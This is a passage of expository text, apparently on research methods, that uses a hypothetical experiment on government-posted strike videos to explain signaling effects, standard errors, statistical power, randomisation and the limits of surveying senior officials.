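| **Government's video** | 30% | 55% |
| **Government's video with the note** | 10% | 55% |
| **Private user's video with the note** | 10% | 50% |

This pattern would support the signaling explanation. The note removes the increase in belief that the strike was real, but people still think the government is more willing to fight, and only when the government posted the video. If the video worked only by persuading people that the strike was real, the third group's figure for resolve should fall back to 50%.

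The standard error measures how much a result is likely to vary by chance. For the difference between two groups of 1,000 with answers near 50%, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 5-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, a little more than the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, so the study could show that the video probably had some effect but not whether the effect was large enough to matter.

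A study of this size would also miss a true 5-point effect about four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 1,570 people per group. For a 2-point effect, they would need about 9,800 per group. One small study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence against signaling. If the researchers also asked about concessions and resistance, they would be more likely to find at least one effect by chance, so they should name their main outcome in advance.

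The researchers decide at random who receives the note, which keeps existing differences between viewers from biasing the comparison. Showing everyone the plain video and looking only at viewers who thought it was fake would be cheaper, but it could bias the result, because people who reject a government's video may already differ from those who accept it, for instance by thinking the government weak.

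An average can also hide opposite reactions, like those in the Asia Society experiment. Asking each person about resolve before and after the video would reveal such a split, if the group without a video also answered twice.

The results would still describe the public rather than senior officials. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon showed that researchers can run such experiments on members of a parliament, but thousands of senior officials are not available to take part. With 100 officials in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups would be about 7 percentage points, so the difference would have to be about 14 points before researchers could distinguish it from chance.
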